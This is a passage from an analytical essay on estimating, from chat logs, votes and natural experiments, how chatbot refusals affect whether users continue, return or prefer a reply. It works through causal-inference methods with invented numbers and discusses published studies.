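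None of these weights belongs in the earlier comparison of 500 and 500. In each of those 1,000 differing pairs, the two refusals were equally likely to be sent, however rarely the model offered an alternative for that prompt. Weighting the pairs by how often the model offers an alternative would correct for an imbalance that doesn't exist, and would turn the gain of 8 points into a loss of 19.

The same problem affects one of Athey and colleagues' suggestions for chatbots. When a provider reports the probability of each reply, the paper proposes drawing two replies and dividing each one's probability by the sum of both. This calculation is correct for a system that first fixes two texts and then chooses between them in proportion to their probabilities. With independent draws, the chance of getting text *a* first and text *b* second is the product of their probabilities, and so is the chance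 of the reverse order. Given that pair of texts, each was therefore equally likely to be the one sent, even if *a* is a far more common reply than *b*.

### Drawing more than one fresh reply

Drawing only one fresh refusal per prompt wastes information, because chance partly determines whether its label differs from that of the refusal the user saw. An analyst can instead draw ten, pair each with the refusal the user saw, and average over the pairs. This weights each conversation by the share of fresh refusals whose label differs from that of the one sent. With enough draws, that share approaches 1 − P, where P is the chance that a refusal of this prompt has the same label as the one sent. In the invented log, the estimate remains 8 points, but the confidence interval narrows from 2.1–13.9 to about 3.8–12.2. The ten pairs share one user and one outcome, so the analyst can't count them as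 independent observations.

These weights still count prompts with inconsistent replies more heavily. To count all prompts equally, the analyst can use 1 ÷ P instead. Athey and colleagues apply such weights to pairs that differ, which suits a platform that chooses from a fixed pair. With independent draws, the analyst has to apply the weights to every conversation, including those whose first fresh refusal happened to match. In the invented log, the users who continued after an alternative then count as 1,250, and those who continued without one count as 1,000. The difference, divided by 3,125 conversations, is again 8 points.

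But the analyst has to estimate P, and dividing by an estimate makes the weights too large on average. If P is 0.2, an estimate too low by 0.1 doubles the weight from 5 to 10, while one too high by 0.1 lowers it only to 3.3. Athey and colleagues calculate the bias as about (1 − P) ÷ (M × P) of the true weight, where M is the number of fresh replies. With P = 0.2 and 20 fresh replies, the bias is about 20%.

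Their solution is to fix the number of matches instead of the number of draws. The analyst keeps drawing refusals until r of them have the same label as the one the user saw. The weight is T ÷ r, where T is the number of draws this took. For example, suppose the user saw a refusal that offered an alternative, and r is 5. If it takes seven new refusals to get five that offer an alternative, the weight is 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4. A single weight may be inaccurate, but the average of T ÷ r is exactly 1 ÷ P for any r.

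The remaining drawback is noise. Athey and colleagues recommend an r between five and ten. When P is one half, r = 5 makes the variance of the estimate about 10% larger than it would be with known probabilities, which widens the confidence interval by about 5%.

Rare labels produce very large weights and require many draws, since the expected number of draws is r ÷ P. Athey and colleagues therefore trim the data, keeping only prompts where the chance of the feature is between κ and 1 − κ. With κ = 0.1 and r = 5, no remaining prompt needs more than 50 draws on average. If the analyst instead used a fixed number of draws, keeping every weight's bias below 5% could take 180 draws per prompt, or about 14 with a correction the paper also derives.

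An operator may also set a maximum number of draws and drop any conversation that reaches it. Suppose the model offers an alternative to 2% of people who send a certain kind of prompt. Conversations in which the user saw an alternative would reach the limit, while the others would need very few draws. Dropping only the first group would unbalance the comparison, so the analyst has to drop all conversations with that kind of prompt.

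Analysts can use the same fresh replies for several features, with a separate count for each. They can also label the replies later for features nobody had thought of before, if the operator stores the full text. If a conversation's stored replies contain too few matches, analysts have to draw more, because keeping only the conversations with enough matches would favor common labels.

### Checking the fresh replies

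All of this assumes that the fresh replies come from the same process as the reply the user saw. Athey and colleagues suggest testing this by calibration. Among prompts for which 70% of fresh refusals offer an alternative, about 70% of the refusals that users saw should offer one too. If only half do, the process has probably changed.

The test needs many fresh replies per prompt, because the observed frequency from a single reply is always 0% or 100%. In the invented log, the fresh refusal offers an alternative in 1,750 conversations, but the user saw an alternative in only 1,250 of them (71%), even though the same model wrote both refusals. An analyst could easily mistake this gap for a failure.

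A simpler check is possible with one fresh reply for each logged reply. Pairs in which only the logged reply shows the behavior should be about as common as pairs in which only the fresh reply does, because each kind has probability q × (1 − q). Among 1,000 differing pairs, chance alone would rarely produce a split more uneven than 531 to 469.

Missing context is a likely reason for failure. Suppose half of an operator's users are nurses, and the chatbot remembers this from earlier conversations. It offers an alternative in 80% of its refusals to nurses and 20% of those to everyone else. The analyst draws fresh refusals without the memory, so the model offers an alternative 20% of the time for all users. For every 100 nurses and 100 others, the differing pairs then look like this:

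| Refusal the user saw | Nurses | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative (fresh one has none) | 64 | 16 |
| No alternative (fresh one has one) | 4 | 16 |

Nurses make up 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. If nurses are 20 percentage points more likely than others to continue whatever the chatbot writes, the analyst would find a 12-point effect where none exists. The unequal shares of nurses show that the groups aren't comparable, but equal shares would be weaker evidence that they are, because two errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

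Random labeling mistakes shrink the estimated effect. Suppose each reply's refusal label is wrong 5% of the time at random. In the main example, about 200 of the 2,125 equal pairs would appear to differ. These pairs contribute no effect, so the estimate falls from 8 points to about 6.5. The estimate shrinks more when few pairs truly differ, as with a model that nearly always refuses. The same judge should label both replies, without seeing what the user did next.

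### Why weighting whole replies fails

Off-policy evaluation is an older way to use a system's randomness. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, a 2026 account of the field, describes it as estimating how well a new policy would perform using data collected under an old policy, without deploying the new one. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The basic method weights each logged outcome by the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

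Reweighting logged replies works well when there are few possible actions. Suppose a chatbot has two stock refusals and sends the first 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. Users continue the conversation after 20% of the first and 30% of the second. To estimate how often users would continue if the chatbot sent each refusal half of the time, the analyst weights the first by 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and the second by 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The estimated continuation rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 20% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 30% = 25%.

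When a model writes its own refusals, nearly every one is unique, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (word fragments). The weight is then a product of many ratios, and *VESPO* (2026) points out that its variance grows exponentially with the length of the reply. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compares a model's first attempts at competition mathematics problems with its attempts after feedback. The average log ratio was 0.13 per token (a factor of about 1.14) but 142 per reply (a factor with 62 digits). Those replies are long, but even a refusal of 50 tokens with the same average ratio per token would have a weight of about 600.

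In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested this kind of weighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They used replies from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to evaluate others. For models or instructions that differed from the original, the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted replies that would give the same precision) was 0.4% to 0.7% of the total, or 20 to 35 replies. For an identical copy of the model, it was 26% when it should have been 100%, so the reported probabilities were unreliable.

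Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the method still ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, because the original model had seldom produced the kinds of reply that the others typically gave. Generating new replies from each system and having a calibrated language model score them got 94% of the rankings right. This works well when the outcome is quality as rated by a judge, but not when the outcome is whether a real user would have left, because no judge can observe that.

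*Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) proposes weighting by features of the reply instead of its exact words. This keeps the weights manageable, but the features have to capture everything about the reply that affects the outcome. Athey and colleagues don't need that assumption, but they estimate only a contrast between replies that one model already gives, which can't predict how users would respond to a new model.

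In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) reduced a health-coaching chatbot's replies to eight categories, based on which of three tools the reply used, if any, and whether its style was concise or detailed. They then estimated the probability of each category from the log. Always using a tool scored best on average, but it appeared to lower satisfaction among users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The study had only seven users and 280 rated replies, so this is weak evidence at most. The estimated probabilities also depend on the log recording whatever influenced the chatbot's choice, a problem that fresh replies avoid.

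### What an operator has to keep

To draw a faithful fresh reply, the analyst needs the same temperature setting and everything the model received, including the operator's system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see), the earlier messages, any memory of past conversations, and any documents or search results the chatbot retrieved. If a separate filter can block a request before it reaches the model, the fresh attempt has to go through the same filter. Many operators don't store all of this, and privacy rules may limit how long they can.

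The analyst also needs the version of the model used in the original conversation. Athey and colleagues report that, as of 2026, providers have kept most older versions available but withdrawn some. Anyone can run an open model indefinitely from a saved copy. The safest course is to generate the second reply during the conversation, or soon afterward in a cheaper batch. This doubles the cost of generation for each conversation included, but the operator can limit the practice to a random sample of conversations.

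Public logs meet only some of these requirements. Vicuna is an open model, so an analyst could still sample new replies to the prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but would have to guess the temperature. WildChat records the settings, but the analysis is possible only for model versions that OpenAI still offers.

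## Long conversations and changes of model or policy

A fresh reply shows what else a user might have read at one point in a conversation. But an operator that tells its model to refuse less changes every reply, and a third refusal may affect a user differently from the first. Kireyev cites research in which a single failure to make progress preceded about 45% of long-term departures from a chatbot, and three or fewer preceded 90%. Those figures don't establish that the failures caused the departures, since users who stayed may have had just as many failures. Estimating the effect of a whole series of replies, or of replacing a model or its rules, requires other methods.

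### Who produces a conversation

*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a hypothetical study that randomly assigns people to discuss politics with a civil or an uncivil chatbot, then asks what they think of democratic institutions. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both get the uncivil chatbot, which opens both conversations the same way. The therapist soon calms things down, while the troll replies with an insult and the exchange escalates. A reader would rate the first transcript as fairly civil and the second as extremely hostile, although both people were in the same group. The traits that made the conversations diverge probably also affect what the two think of democracy, so any difference in attitudes between people with hostile transcripts and people with civil ones would partly reflect those traits.

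Refusals raise the same problem. A user has to ask five times to receive five refusals, so conversations with many refusals are long. An analyst who counted refusals per conversation could easily mistake this for evidence that refusals keep people talking.

Fresh and Shin separate several effects that researchers tend to run together. Three of them matter most for refusals:

| Effect of | Question about refusals | What the comparison needs |
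|---|---|---|
| One message | After the same conversation so far, would the user have stayed if the model had answered this request? | Chance decides the reply, given the conversation so far |
| A policy | Would more users stay if the operator deployed a more permissive model? | Chance decides which model each user gets |
| A realized conversation | Would this user have stayed after a friendly exchange with one refusal instead of a hostile one with five? | The course of the conversation is unrelated to the user's traits |

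The last condition almost never holds. The policy effect is the easiest to estimate and usually the one an operator needs, but it averages over very different conversations and doesn't show which feature of the policy mattered. Estimating it also requires the policy to be the same for every user. If a chatbot learns from earlier conversations which arguments work, later users get a different policy from earlier ones.

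The effect of a message depends on where it comes in the conversation. In Fresh and Shin's example, "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" sounds sincere after a respectful exchange and patronizing after a series of dismissive replies. A stock refusal probably also reads differently the fifth time than the first.

The effects of individual messages also don't add up to the effect of a policy. Suppose the model could have either answered or refused a user's second request, and would have refused the third either way. The effect of answering the second request is then the effect of one answer followed by a refusal, but a permissive policy would have answered both requests.

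### Why later messages need different treatment

Suppose an operator wants to know how many users would return the next day if its model refused their first two requests, and how many would return if it answered both. In a hypothetical log of 2,000 conversations, the model refused or answered the first request at random. The user's second message was angry after 60% of refusals and 20% of answers. The model then refused 80% of angry messages and 20% of calm ones.

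| First reply | Second message | Second reply | Conversations | User returns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Angry | Refusal | 480 | 96 | 20% |
| Refusal | Angry | Answer | 120 | 36 | 30% |
| Refusal | Calm | Refusal | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Refusal | Calm | Answer | 320 | 192 | 60% |
| Answer | Angry | Refusal | 160 | 32 | 20% |
| Answer | Angry | Answer | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Answer | Calm | Refusal | 160 | 80 | 50% |
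| Answer | Calm | Answer | 640 | 384 | 60% |

Of the 560 users with two refusals, 136 (24%) returned, compared with 396 of the 680 users with two answers (58%). Comparing the groups directly gives a gap of 34 points, which overstates the effect of refusals on returning, because angry users seldom return and make up 86% of the first group. Their share is that high partly because the model refuses angry messages more often.

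Adjusting for anger as if it had been present from the start makes the estimated gap too small, because it assumes that users are equally angry after either first reply. Overall, 40% of second messages are angry. Weighting by that share gives 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 50% = 38% for two refusals and 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 60% = 48% for two answers, a gap of 10 points.

Anger is both a confounder of the second reply and a result of the first. Epidemiologists call such a variable a time-varying confounder and handle it with the g-formula, which weights by how common anger is after each first reply:

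E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σ E[Y | A₁ = a₁, L = l, A₂ = a₂] × Pr(L = l | A₁ = a₁).

Here A₁ and A₂ are the two replies, L is the tone of the message between them, and the sum runs over its possible values l. Two refusals give 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%, and two answers give 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 60% = 54%. Refusing twice instead of answering twice therefore lowers the result by 22 percentage points. The second refusal accounts for 10 of these points, and the anger that followed the first refusal accounts for the other 12.

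Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, check the g-formula on 15,000 hypothetical people whose potential outcomes are all known. Without either of two exposures, 66% of them would have had the outcome. The estimate of this figure is 39% if the analysis ignores the variable between the exposures, 59% if it treats that variable as a baseline characteristic, and exactly 66% if it uses the g-formula.

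The formula depends on a two-part assumption called sequential exchangeability. The first reply must be unrelated to what users would do under each pair of replies, given what the analyst knew beforehand. Among conversations with the same first reply and the same kind of second message, the second reply must also be unrelated to what users would do under each pair of replies. The formula also requires overlap at both replies.

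Fresh and Shin doubt that the second part usually holds, because a recorded history may miss traits, such as engagement or changing beliefs, that shape both later messages and the outcome. This is less of a worry for a chatbot if the log contains the model's entire input, since conversations with identical inputs have the same chance of a refusal. But long histories hardly ever repeat. Even with only two kinds of reply and two tones, 256 different histories can precede the fifth reply. So the analyst has to group histories by a few features, such as "angry" or "calm", and anything those features omit can confound the comparison.

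In real logs, some users leave after the first reply. The g-formula can treat leaving as a third value of L, alongside angry and calm. Dropping those users instead would hide any effect of the first refusal on leaving.

### Crisis counseling by text message

A study of human counselors shows that these problems matter in practice. In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) analyzed logs from Crisis Text Line, where volunteers text with people in distress. They asked whether the service should give more conversations to counselors with certain habits, such as writing long messages or using positive language.

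Counselors choose their shifts, and the people who write in differ by time of day. Suicidal thoughts came up in 28% of morning conversations and 22% of afternoon ones. Counselors also react to the person they are talking to. They write "you're welcome" after someone thanks them, so the phrase is more common in successful conversations but doesn't cause the success.

The service assigns people to counselors more or less at random within a shift, so Zhang and colleagues addressed the first problem by comparing only counselors who had worked in the same three-month period, on the same weekday and in the same six-hour block. For the second, they measured each counselor's habits in even-numbered conversations and the outcomes in odd-numbered ones, because a grateful person in one conversation can't improve the outcome of another.

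The study used the first 80 conversations from each of 4,861 counselors who had taken at least that many. One outcome was whether the person being counseled rated the conversation as helpful. Only 29% of conversations received a rating, and 87% of those ratings were positive. The other outcome was whether the conversation came to a proper close, which 72% did, or ended when the person stopped replying.

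Conversations that closed properly averaged 28.4 messages, compared with 20.0 for the others. Counselors with longer conversations also had many more proper closes. But abandoning a conversation makes it shorter, and most of that association disappeared when the team measured length and outcome in separate conversations. Within shifts, it was no longer statistically significant. The apparent benefit of positive language was also largely due to circumstances, perhaps because people who are easier to help draw out more positive replies. Writing longer messages and echoing the other person's words were more robust predictors of good ratings.

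Zhang and colleagues then used these habits to predict which of two counselors on the same shift would get better ratings. They were right 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For proper closes, they were right 50.8% of the time. In a simulation, giving all of a shift's conversations to the quarter of counselors predicted to do best improved ratings in 74% of 55 shifts. The simulation assumes that those counselors would do equally well with roughly four times the work.

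These results depend on nearly random assignment, but the service gave priority to clear cases of suicidal thoughts. They also concern the effect of getting one counselor rather than another, so telling every counselor to write more might achieve nothing if long messages are merely a sign of eloquence.

An operator that assigns users to models at random could copy Zhang and colleagues' design by measuring how often each model refuses in one set of conversations and how often its users continue in another set. But their study compared thousands of counselors. An operator with five models could not tell whether users leave the models that refuse most because of the refusals or because those models are slower or less capable.

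### Comparing changes over time

When an operator changes its refusal policy in one place and not in another, the second place can show what would have happened anyway. Suppose a company loosens the policy in its phone app but leaves its website alone. The table shows how often users continue after opening with a risky prompt:

| | Month before | Month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| App (new policy) | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
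| Website (old policy) | 31% | 33% | +2 points |

Continuation in the app rose by 6 points, but it also rose by 2 on the website, where the policy stayed the same. Difference-in-differences subtracts the website's change from the app's, which gives an effect of 6 − 2 = 4 points. The app and the website can have different kinds of users, as long as the gap between their continuation rates would have stayed the same without the policy change.

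That condition, the parallel trends assumption, is that continuation in the app would also have risen by 2 points without the new policy. It fails if the company redesigned the app in the same month or if a news story sent new users mainly to the website. It also depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as proportions. If the website's rate had risen from 10% to 12%, the change would still be 2 points and the estimate still 4 points. But that is a rise of one fifth, and the same proportional rise would have taken the app from 30% to 36% even without the policy.

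*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the econometrics, recommends plotting the difference between the groups for several periods before the change. If the difference between the app and the website was already growing or shrinking, the assumption is doubtful. A flat line is reassuring only if the data were precise enough to reveal a trend large enough to matter, so the review also recommends checking the power of this test. The analyst should also report how the result changes if the assumption is somewhat wrong. In the example, if the two trends might have differed by up to 1 point, the effect could be from 3 to 5 points.

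Sampling error adds to this, since the estimate combines four noisy percentages. With 2,000 conversations per percentage, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 8.1 points, even if every conversation came from a different user.

### A new policy changes which prompts the model refuses

Because the policy change affects which conversations are refused, looking only at refused conversations would mean comparing different kinds of conversations before and after the change.

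Suppose a chatbot receives 200 severe prompts and 800 borderline ones each month. Users continue after 10% of the severe prompts and 40% of the borderline ones whatever the reply, so refusals have no effect. The old policy refuses all the severe prompts and 300 of the borderline ones. The new policy refuses only the severe prompts.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Refused conversations | 500 | 200 |
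| User continues after a refusal | 140 (28%) | 20 (10%) |
| All risky conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| User continues | 340 (34%) | 340 (34%) |

The continuation rate after refusals falls from 28% to 10% because the model has stopped refusing the prompts whose senders usually continue. The drop could be misread as a sign that the new refusals drive people away. Among all risky conversations, the rate is 34% under both policies, which correctly indicates no effect. The analyst should therefore compare all conversations at a given risk level, whether or not the model refused. The same version of the scoring tool should be used for prompts from both periods, because an update could change which conversations count as risky.

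Even this comparison can become misleading over time, because once people learn that a chatbot has become more permissive, some will bring it requests they used to take elsewhere. Following only users who were active before the change excludes newcomers, but those users may also start making different requests.

### Just above and just below a threshold

Some services run a classifier on each message and act when the score passes a fixed cutoff. Messages scoring just above the cutoff are nearly the same as those just below it, but the service treats them differently. A regression discontinuity design compares what happens next in the two groups.

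*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied it to Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. The data covered 412 million comments. The team used each user's first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold.

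The design is "fuzzy" because the score doesn't fully determine what happens. Facebook may delete a comment below the threshold after a user reports it, and other systems may spare one above. The estimate therefore divides one jump by another:

effect = jump in the outcome at the threshold ÷ jump in the probability of deletion at the threshold.

For example, suppose a chatbot's filter blocks most prompts that score 0.80 or more. Just below that score, users get a refusal 30% of the time, because the model refuses some prompts on its own. Just above it, they get a refusal 80% of the time. The share of users who continue drops from 32% to 27% at the same point. Per 100 prompts, the filter adds 50 refusals and 5 fewer users continue, so each additional refusal lowers the chance of continuing by 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 percentage points on average.

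For people without recent violations, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that deleting a comment reduced the number they posted in the next seven days by 4.6, from about 13 among users just below the threshold. It also reduced how often Facebook hid or deleted their later comments, by 0.12 from an average of 0.23. Over 28 days, the reduction in rule-breaking was still clear, at 0.19, but the reduction in comments was 2.0 and not statistically significant. The team concludes that deletion deterred people from breaking rules but not from commenting. The conclusion about commenting is uncertain, because the 28-day interval runs from 10.1 fewer comments to 6.1 more. Hiding a comment had no significant effect, which is unsurprising if people don't notice it.

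These figures compare deletion with hiding, because Facebook already hid comments just below the deletion threshold. Users whose comments were deleted also received a warning, so the figures combine the effects of deletion and the warning. The design measures effects only at the cutoff, where the classifier is least sure, not for blatant violations.

For chatbots, the main advantage of regression discontinuity is that it works even when the model is consistent. If a filter blocked every prompt scoring above 0.80 and the model answered every prompt below, researchers could still compare prompts just above and just below the cutoff, but they couldn't use sampling randomness.

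The design works only if users on either side of the cutoff are alike and nothing else changes there. Chatbot users can easily make the two groups differ. Someone whose prompt scores 0.81 may reword it until it gets through at 0.79, so the prompts just below the cutoff would come from unusually persistent people. Using only each user's first risky prompt would reduce this problem, and a pile-up of prompts just below 0.80 would reveal it. The design also fails if the service shows a warning or a helpline number above the cutoff, because something else then changes there.

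### Using a new system prompt as an instrument

The same division works for anything else that changes the chance of a refusal. Suppose an operator changes the system prompt for a random half of its users, instructing the model to refuse only when necessary. Refusals of risky prompts fall from 40% to 25%, and continuation rises from 30% to 33%. If the new prompt affects users only by preventing refusals, each prevented refusal raises continuation by 3 ÷ 0.15 = 20 points on average.

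Economists call the system prompt in this calculation an instrument. Athey and colleagues describe the choice between two algorithms in the same way, and note that an instruction to be friendly makes replies friendlier on average but not in every case. The 20 points are therefore a local effect, which applies only to conversations where the new instruction turned a refusal into an answer, and not to those where the model would have refused under both prompts or answered under both.

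Fresh and Shin list four conditions for using an instrument in conversations:

- **Relevance:** the new prompt has to change how often the model refuses. The analyst can see this in the log.
- **Independence:** which prompt a user gets has to be unrelated to how the user would behave. Random assignment ensures this, but switching everyone over on one day does not.
- **Exclusion:** the new prompt must affect the outcome only through refusals.
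- **Monotonicity:** the new prompt must not cause refusals of requests that the model would otherwise have answered.

Exclusion is the hardest assumption to defend, because an instruction to refuse less may also make the model's answers warmer or longer. If warmer answers account for 1 of the 3 points, the true effect of a refusal is 2 ÷ 0.15 = 13.3 points, and the estimate is 6.7 points too high. Dividing by a small change in the refusal rate magnifies even a minor violation. Replacing the whole model violates exclusion far more seriously.

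Monotonicity can't hold exactly when a model samples its replies, since some users will be refused by chance under the more permissive prompt. These chance refusals don't bias the estimate as long as the new prompt doesn't make refusal more likely for any kind of request. An operator can test this by sending a set of logged requests to the model several times under each system prompt. If refusals fell for questions about hacking but rose for questions about medicines, the two effects would partly cancel and the 20 points would have no clear meaning.

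### What researchers have learned from real changes

Companies have abruptly changed their models or policies several times, but no published study appears to have used such a change to estimate from conversation logs how refusals affect users. The closest case is from 2023 and relies on public posts.

In February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered the companion chatbot Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's developer removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide. The chatbot had previously played along, but now it in effect refused by replying "let's change the subject." De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023 and used a language model to label their sentiment.

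Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. De Freitas and colleagues compared the change with the same weeks of 2022 to allow for the time of year. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point in 2022, a difference of 12 points. They also compared it with the period around another Replika update, in June 2023, when the negative share fell by 4 points, which gives a difference of 15 points.

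This is good evidence that the change upset the people who posted. It is weaker evidence that it upset the typical user, because posts became much more frequent after the update and may have come from different people. Besides getting refusals, users lost, without warning, a feature they had paid for in a chatbot that many of them regarded as a partner, while the company tightened its age checks. Their situation was very different from that of someone who gets an occasional refusal from a general-purpose assistant.

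Seven weeks later, Replika let everyone who had signed up before February 1 go back to the old version. The company could therefore compare users who joined just before that date with those who joined just after. But both groups would have had only a few days with the old version, so the company would learn little from the comparison about long-standing users.

The best-known change since then is OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, which many people had grown attached to. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when launching GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and later retired it from regular use (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic", but the study assesses the models and doesn't measure effects on users.

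Two studies examine Reddit posts. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that at least 406 of 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 in the week after its release (30.5%) involved emotional engagement with the chatbot, although an earlier estimate put such uses at only 1.8% of the total. This suggests the change affected these users most, but people with an emotional attachment may also be more likely to complain in public. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) compared posts about AI companions before and after the release. Posts reacting to model changes rose by 0.85 standard deviations, while posts about creativity and sharing fell by 0.69. A surge in one topic can reduce the share of the others even if nobody loses interest in them, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other events that week. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in far more than its refusals, so these results can't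 be attributed to refusals alone.

Difference-in-differences can give a wrong estimate of an age restriction's effect, even though adults are a natural comparison group, because teenagers may sign up again as adults. On November 25, 2025, Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, barred underage users from open-ended conversations. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that enforcement was weak and that young people could easily sign up with a false age. If 200 of 1,000 teenagers switch to adult accounts and nobody leaves the site, teenage accounts fall by 200, adult accounts rise by 200, and difference-in-differences shows a loss of 400 users.

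The limited research on such restrictions relies on users' own accounts. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users supported limits on sexual content for minors but described total restrictions as taking away something that helped them cope. They asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. These accounts suggest outcomes worth measuring, such as whether people find support elsewhere, but they don't show how common such losses were.

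## User votes and ratings as evidence

A vote or rating takes one click and is attached to a reply or conversation that researchers can examine. Forum posts after a model change come only from people who felt strongly enough to write them, and few concern one identifiable reply. Votes and ratings also measure whether users liked what they got, which re-engagement doesn't.

### Refusals in side-by-side votes

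On Chatbot Arena, a service from the team behind LMSYS-Chat-1M, a visitor writes a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) started with 57,477 of these comparisons and kept the 49,938 in which the visitor had sent only one prompt, so that each vote concerned a single pair of replies.

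Models decline requests for different reasons, so Pasch sorted the replies into five types. An ethical refusal cites safety, law or decency, or simply turns down a request such as one for help hacking a computer. A technical refusal says that the model can't do the task, for example because it has no access to today's gold price. Ethical and technical disclaimers state the same kinds of reservations but then attempt the task. Everything else is a normal reply. A reply that declines and suggests a legal alternative still counts as a refusal.

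Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", labeled 3,500 replies from the resulting comparisons by hand, and used most of them to train a classifier. On replies held back for testing, it picked the right type 88% of the time. But normal replies are much more common in the full dataset than in that test. If the classifier mistook just 1% of the roughly 87,000 normal replies for ethical refusals, the mislabeled replies would make up about a third of all replies labeled as ethical refusals. Normal replies win far more often than refusals, so these mistakes would make refusals look more popular than they are.

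| Type of reply | Number | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins against a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 31% | 33% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 28% | 34% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 31% | 39% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 39% | 46% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 41% | 51% | 4% |

Ethical refusals lost about six times as often as they won. Voters were much more tolerant of replies that expressed an ethical concern and then helped. Such replies won slightly more often than normal replies overall, but probably because many of them competed against refusals. Against normal replies, they won only 27% of the time.

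Pasch also ran a regression that controls for which models replied, the length of each reply and how closely it matched the prompt. In this regression, an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points and a technical refusal lowers it by 21.4. Refusals are usually short, so controlling for length means comparing them with unusually short answers, and the regression doesn't give the full effect of refusals as people normally encounter them.

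Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones because they seem judgmental. The difference could also come from the prompts. If one model says it can't look up the gold price, the other probably can't either, so the user has no good answer to prefer. When one model refuses for ethical reasons, the other can often supply what the user wanted. Ethical refusals could therefore lose more often even if nobody minded their tone.

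### What the shared prompt settles

Kireyev objects that Pasch makes no causal adjustment and that a vote doesn't measure whether users continue. The first objection is a little harsh. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt from the same person, so neither the riskiness of the prompt nor the person's patience can explain why one reply beat the other. Kireyev needs embeddings and moderation scores to approximate this control. But it applies only within pairs, so differences between prompts can still affect the comparison of the 8% win rate for ethical refusals with the 36% for normal replies.

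Even within a pair, the two models differ in more than whether they refused. For example, a model that is weak at chemistry and refuses a chemistry question might have lost the vote even if it had answered. Pasch's regression controls for each model's average quality, but not for how it would have answered that particular prompt. A refusal and an answer from the same model would make a cleaner comparison.

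Many visitors also come to test the models, and Pasch warns that they may not represent chatbot users in general. Someone who sends a risky prompt to find out which model complies will probably vote for that model, even if they have no use for the answer.

A vote also doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one response. If 100 visitors would all rate an answer 7 out of 10 and a refusal 6, the answer wins 100 votes to none, just as it would if they rated the refusal 0. Visitors also see the refusal next to an answer, which makes it obvious that a model could have helped, whereas ordinary users see only the refusal. A 4% win rate for refusals could therefore occur even if most people accept a refusal when they get one. It is also consistent with the much smaller losses in re-engagement that Kireyev estimates (3 to 17 points for about half the models).

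### Sensitive prompts and longer refusals

OpenAI's moderation tool didn't flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. Many of these prompts were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Pasch concludes that people are more willing to accept a refusal when the request is clearly harmful.

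That may be true, but flagged prompts are also more likely to make both models refuse. Suppose an ethical refusal wins 4% of the time against an answer and 20% of the time against another refusal, whatever the prompt. If both models refuse in 19% of the unflagged comparisons and 44% of the flagged ones, the win rates would be 7% and 11%, even though people feel the same way about the refusals in both groups. The ties fit this explanation. Refusals of prompts about illegal activity won 15% of the time, one of the highest rates, but 51% of those comparisons were ties. Comparing only pairs in which the other model answered would help settle the question.

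The differences between smaller categories deserve even less weight because each category contains so few refusals. Refusals of hateful prompts won 17% of the time (about 7 of 41), and refusals of sexual prompts won 5% (about 2 of 42).

Pasch also found that, among ethical refusals, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a 9-percentage-point higher chance of winning (95% interval roughly 3 to 15). Refusals that stuck more closely to the subject of the prompt won slightly more often, by 1.6 points per standard deviation. For technical refusals, length made no significant difference.

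Pasch recommends that refusals give reasons or offer alternatives, but he measured neither. Longer refusals may contain more of both, or they may only look more thorough. Some may also be partly helpful replies that the classifier mislabeled as refusals, and voters like such replies better. These comparisons are also between responses to different prompts, so they lose the main advantage of side-by-side voting.

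### From votes to market shares

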